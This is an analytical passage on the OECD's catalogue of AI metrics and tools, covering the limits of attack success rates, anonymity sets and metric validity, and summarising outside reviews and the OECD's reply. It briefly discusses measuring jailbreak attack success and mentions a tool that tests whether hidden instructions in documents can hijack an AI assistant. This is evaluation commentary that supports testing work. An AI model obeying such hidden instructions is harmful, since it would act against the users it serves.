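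A reader can't work out the share of goals on which a system fails from the attack success rate alone. Suppose a developer tests 100 harmful goals with ten attempts at each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, for an attack success rate of 5%. The system fails on 5% of the goals if every attempt at five goals succeeded, but on half of them if one attempt succeeded at each of 50 goals. A developer should publish both rates, along with the number of attempts per goal.

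Small tests also give imprecise results. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the measured success rate is 0%, but at the 95% confidence level this is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

The OECD recommends the metric both for comparing attack techniques and for strengthening models, which require different tests. To compare two models, a developer has to use the same attacks on both, because otherwise a higher rate might only reflect a more skilled attacker. The rate can also improve for bad reasons, since a chatbot that refuses every request would never produce a harmful answer. The entry's claim that minimising the rate "ensures" safe deployment is therefore wrong.

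### Anonymity set size

The catalogue's privacy metrics include the size of the anonymity set, which the OECD describes as the crowd into which a person can blend. The size is the number of people an adversary cannot tell apart. If 25 patients in a hospital's data share the same age band, sex and postcode, and the adversary knows only those facts about one of them, the size is 25.

The size of an anonymity set depends heavily on what the adversary knows. If the adversary knows the same patient's exact date of birth, the set might shrink to one. The size also doesn't measure what the data reveal about the people in the set. If all 25 patients have the same diagnosis, the adversary learns the target's diagnosis without identifying the right record.

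This metric suits data that a hospital wants to publish, but it doesn't cover the risk that a trained model will repeat private text from its training data. Another OECD record describes a test for that risk, which researchers applied to Smart Compose, Google's text-completion system trained on millions of users' emails. A company could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, so the label "privacy" is too broad to help a developer choose between them. The OECD also lists a survey of privacy metrics with eight questions for choosing one that fits a given situation, which would be a good place for a developer to start.

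### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a number measures the property it is supposed to measure. People who design hiring tests have worried about this for decades, and the EEOC's guidelines accept three kinds of evidence for it. Each has a rough equivalent for AI metrics:

| Evidence | For a hiring test | For an AI metric |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict performance in the job | A low attack success rate in testing predicts few successful attacks in use |
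| Content | The test covers important parts of the job | The attempts resemble those the system will face |
| Construct | The test measures a trait that matters for the job | A model's complexity score tracks how well people understand it |

Under the guidelines, an employer generally needs evidence of validity to keep using a test that has an adverse impact. The OECD's metric entries have fields for citations and GitHub stars but none for such evidence. This matters because a score can look "deceptively simple to interpret", as Kaye and Dixon (2023) warn in *Risky Analysis*. They found that tools for governing AI can create false confidence when nobody evaluates them, though they expect well-designed tools to help when people use them for their intended purpose.

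Imperfect metrics can still be useful. Nobody can check a bank's bare claim that its loan system is fair. But if the bank reports a conditional disparity of 0.02 by type of loan, a regulator with the data can recalculate the figure, and a critic can argue that type of loan was the wrong condition. At Berkeley, the overall disparity in admissions was a poor guide to how departments treated women, but it gave people a reason to look at the departments.

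A metric can also support comparisons over time even when it isn't good enough to support absolute claims. Suppose 12% of a fixed set of 1,000 attacks succeed against one version of a system and 3% succeed against the next. The new version is probably harder to attack in at least some ways, even if the set represents real attackers poorly. That inference fails if the developer trained the new version on those attacks.

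## What outside reviews found

In 2023, the year the Catalogue launched, the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed it alongside other tools that governments and international bodies offer for checking AI systems. In the resulting report, *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon concluded that more than a third of these tools use or mention measures that researchers consider unreliable or unsuitable.

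The two authors have ties to the OECD. They disclose in the report that both belong to its network of AI experts and that Dixon was in the group that drafted the OECD AI Principles. Andrews writes in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that Dixon also helped create the Catalogue. These ties don't seem to have softened their criticism, but may help explain why they want the OECD to set the standard for such catalogues.

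### Seven tools out of 18

Kaye and Dixon looked at more than 30 tools and related projects and studied 18 in detail. They left out companies' own tools and most of those from state and local governments. The whole Catalogue counts as one of the 18, alongside much smaller items such as a Canadian questionnaire and Chile's rules for buying AI. They used research published between 2017 and 2023 to choose three disputed measures to look for: SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule from US hiring.

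Seven of the 18 tools (39%) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of the three. This criterion is broad enough to include Chile's standard bidding terms, which mention that LIME could be used to explain a model. It also includes the US Government Accountability Office, which gives IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, as an example of guidance to consider. Kaye and Dixon object to the toolkit because one of its algorithms draws on a 2015 paper that generalises the four-fifths rule. But a developer could use most of the toolkit's algorithms and metrics without using the rule.

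Press coverage made the finding sound more serious. VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools include "faulty fixes", and Andrews wrote that more than a third had "critical flaws". Kaye used similar language in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*. The review shows that seven tools refer to methods with known weaknesses, but not how many people misused those methods or whether any AI system became less fair as a result.

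Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what SHAP values represent. Some trusted the tools because they were popular. The OECD displays citations and GitHub stars on its SHAP entry, which could encourage readers to trust SHAP for the same reason. LIME can produce two different explanations when run twice on the same case, because it alters inputs at random.

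Kaye and Dixon call the use of all three measures "off-label", comparing it to prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved for. The term suits the four-fifths rule, which US agencies wrote for hiring and which some software applies to other decisions in other countries. It suits LIME less well, because explaining complex models is LIME's intended purpose. The OECD lists LIME software with the description "Explaining the predictions of any machine learning classifier". The complaint is that LIME may explain these models badly, and telling developers to use it only as intended would not fix that.

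### Twelve entries or fifteen

Kaye and Dixon's report gives two counts of the disputed items in the Catalogue. One passage gives "at least 12", which covers the entries that use SHAP or LIME. An appendix lists 15, the number Andrews reported, because it also includes three entries based on the four-fifths rule.

The web addresses in Kaye and Dixon's footnotes show which half of the Catalogue each entry belongs to:

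| Disputed measure | In the tools section | In the metrics section |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and related methods | 5 | 4 |
| LIME | 2 | 1 |
| Four-fifths rule | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |

The total of 15 would be 17 if it counted each Catalogue record separately. Kaye and Dixon cite two records for AI Fairness 360 and two for InterpretML, Microsoft's explanation toolkit, but count each toolkit once. SHAP and LIME already count twice each, as a tool and as a metric.

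The criticism is a poor fit for two of the five metrics, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley. They share SHAP's basis in game theory, but they value training examples and do not explain predictions, so evidence that SHAP can mislead people about why a model refused a loan has little bearing on them. That leaves SHAP, LIME and ShapleyVIC, out of the more than 100 metrics the OECD had at the end of 2023.

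The count of three is low partly because Kaye and Dixon looked for only three measures. They would not have counted, for example, an entry that overstated what an attack success rate can show. Their figures are best read as a minimum for the Catalogue's problems.

Their report also shows that the public could see metrics in the Catalogue by September 2023 at the latest, two months before the paper by Xia and colleagues. They describe the Catalogue as it stood that month, when it already had metrics for privacy and model performance.

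### What the reviewers want entries to state

Kaye and Dixon propose extending the framework that the OECD published in 2021 for describing tools. Among their additions are:

- the context in which a tool is meant to be used;
- evidence that it is valid and reliable for its stated purpose;
- reviews and ratings from users;
- what happens to users' data;
- who funded it, and who has a commercial interest in it.

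They also want developers to document the contexts where a method should not be used, and to give users a way to complain. Organisations that run large catalogues should require thorough documentation before publishing an entry.

For demographic disparity, such an entry could warn that the overall figure can mislead when applicants choose between departments with very different acceptance rates. For AI Fairness 360, it would state that IBM developed the toolkit and donated it to a Linux Foundation project in 2020. IBM also sells AI systems, so a buyer might want to know that it helped design the test. Kaye and Dixon point to Chile's approach to this problem, where the public body buying a system, rather than the seller, decides which fairness metrics are appropriate.

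Contributors could fill in most of these fields in an afternoon. Evidence of validity is much harder to provide because someone has to carry out the studies. Kaye and Dixon suggest a repeating cycle of planning, testing, reviewing and improving, borrowed from the quality-management standard ISO 9001, but they do not estimate its cost or say who would pay. Even so, developers would learn more from an entry marked "no validation studies known" than from the OECD's current entries.

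### The OECD's reply

Karine Perset, replying for the OECD in Andrews's article, said that it was aware of the concerns and agreed with them, but could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend any. She said the OECD was working on a way for people to report possible problems with a tool, and that it took feedback on options for "red-teaming" methods such as SHAP and LIME, which means deliberately trying to make them fail. Dixon told VentureBeat that the OECD was willing to work with her organisation, and that concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvements to AI governance tools within six months.

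Perset's point about capacity is reasonable for the tools section. If checking an entry properly took two days, checking 1,000 entries would take one person about nine years. But checking 100 metrics would take that person less than a year, so the OECD could have started with those.

Perset's answer is also hard to reconcile with the OECD's promise to vet submissions, which it was still making in July 2026. In its disclosures, the OECD says it asks contributors to check their own information and does "not independently verify" its accuracy, completeness or validity. That statement is closer to Perset's answer, and developers would be wise to rely on it rather than on the promise.

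The OECD does not appear to have built the promised reporting feature. Its general description of the Catalogue mentions no such feature and gives only a link for contacting the OECD. The SHAP entry has a "Modify this metric" link, and tool entries have a similar one. A critic might use these links to suggest a correction, but the OECD does not present them as a way to report problems, and a correction does not help other readers until someone accepts it.

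The OECD has not added warnings to the disputed metrics either. In February 2026 it still listed SHAP without mentioning any limits, and its entry for LIME recommended the method for helping people "understand and trust" decisions in "critical fields like healthcare, finance, and legal decision-making". But according to some of the research that Kaye and Dixon cite, developers should if possible use models for high-stakes decisions that are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation method. The OECD has rewritten its SHAP entry at least once, so adding a sentence about limits should not be difficult.

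Kaye told Hendrix that influential organisations need to evaluate such methods better before publishing them. The OECD still publishes them first and leaves users to evaluate them.

### Which properties the tools cover

Kaye and Dixon examined whether particular methods were sound. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted how many tools the OECD lists for each objective. The OECD listed 938 tools on 17 July 2025, up from 700 at the end of 2023. The researchers used the full list, which avoided the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but they did not count metrics.

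Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools addressed explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Educational tools, such as training courses, were the least common type. Papademas and colleagues suggest that developers build tools for whatever is easiest to measure or most in demand, and that the work of explaining or securing a model is often too specific to turn into a general-purpose tool. This is plausible, but they cannot test it with their counts.

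The reviewers separately examined 24 trust and quality marks, which certify that an AI system or organisation meets certain criteria. Most apply when a system is being tested or is already running, and few cover its design or data collection. If a bank trains a loan model on biased records, such a mark might reveal the bias only after the bank has paid to build the model.

The main limitation, which Papademas and colleagues acknowledge, is that they took the OECD's labels as given. ChatGPT assigns some of those labels, and the line between transparency and explainability is especially unclear. The OECD Principles combine the two in one principle. If a tool for explaining predictions is labelled only under transparency, it adds to the apparent surplus of transparency tools and the apparent shortage of explainability tools. The researchers recognize that the definitions are ambiguous but still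 conclude that explainability is neglected.

Kaye and Dixon had the opposite impression, finding that most of the tools they reviewed emphasised fairness and explainability above other goals. Their review is based mostly on government guidance, while the other uses a long list that includes a great deal of software. A government can easily name explainability as a goal without supplying any means of achieving it.

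The shortage may not extend to the metrics section. On the page of 20 metrics compared earlier, six are explanation methods, and a few others score how complex a model's behaviour is or how well a simpler model can approximate it. One page is weak evidence, but the small number of tools doesn't necessarily mean the Catalogue has little to offer a developer who wants to explain a model.

The number of tools is a rough guide to coverage. AI Fairness 360, which has about 70 metrics, counts as one tool, and so does a short checklist. The analysis also doesn't account for quality, so fairness with ten poor tools would appear better covered than security with one excellent tool.

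The security gap may be closing. Of 20 tools that the OECD dates between 12 October and 12 November 2026, at least six are mainly about the security of AI systems. One tests whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an AI assistant, and another grades the connectors that AI agents use to reach outside software. None of the 20 is mainly about explainability or environmental impact.

### The missing metrics for accountability

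Xia and colleagues at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, are unusual in commenting specifically on the metrics section. They call it comprehensive but say it concentrates on technical requirements for models and has no metrics for accountability. They built their own catalogue to fill that gap.

The review drew on 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, found by searching academic databases and the wider web. It derived 11 "process metrics" from them, grouped under three questions: who is responsible for a system, whether others can check what was done, and what remedy exists when something goes wrong. It paired these with "resource metrics", which cover the tools and frameworks an organisation needs, and "product metrics", which cover the documents and other outputs it should produce.

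For example, a bank can use a metric from the OECD's list to calculate whether its loan model rejects women at a higher rate. With the accountability metrics, it would instead check whether a named person has to act on that result and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. Both kinds of metric matter, because a bank could measure a disparity every month without acting on it.

Most of the accountability metrics are yes-or-no questions, which Xia and colleagues describe as a first step. A bank could answer yes to having an appeals process even if it rejected every appeal. To judge whether the process works, a reviewer would need to know how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often they succeed. Xia and colleagues drew their metrics from existing literature and did not test whether organisations that score well handle complaints better.

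Xia and colleagues describe the OECD's metrics as "model-level", which is mostly fair. However, the size of an anonymity set describes a dataset, and the equal outcomes metric concerns what happens to patients after a hospital starts using a model. They made their comparison in 2023, and the OECD may have added accountability metrics since.

None of these reviewers studied the people who use the metrics section. Kaye and Dixon interviewed experts and read research, Papademas and colleagues counted labels, and Xia and colleagues wrote a few lines comparing the OECD's collection with others. Their work does not show whether the Catalogue helps developers choose better metrics, or whether many developers use it.

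### The evaluation gap

The most recent criticism appeared on the OECD's website on 31 July 2026, in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, although it concerns AI testing in general. Lee Tiedrich, who wrote it alone, led the Duke University students who contributed to the Catalogue. The views are hers and not necessarily the OECD's.

Tiedrich argues that current evaluations often fail to predict how AI will perform in real use. She relies on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, which gives two reasons: test results can be inflated, and test conditions can differ from real ones. For example, a company that tests a customer-service chatbot only on polite, well-spelled questions may learn little about how it will handle angry customers. Tiedrich thinks better evaluations would give policymakers firmer evidence and help people judge when to trust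 a system, and could also make trusted AI cheaper.

Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm with which Tiedrich is affiliated, names three elements of her roadmap, including testing AI applications throughout their life cycles and balancing standardisation with customisation. Testing throughout the life cycle would address the late start that Papademas and colleagues found in trust marks. Conditional demographic disparity is a good candidate for balancing standardisation with customisation because every organisation could use the same formula, with a university comparing applicants within departments and a bank comparing them by type of loan.

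The last element is tailoring evaluations to the different organisations that develop, supply and use AI. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't calculate Data Shapley because it doesn't have the training data, but it can compare the model's error rates across its own patients, which the developer may be unable to do.
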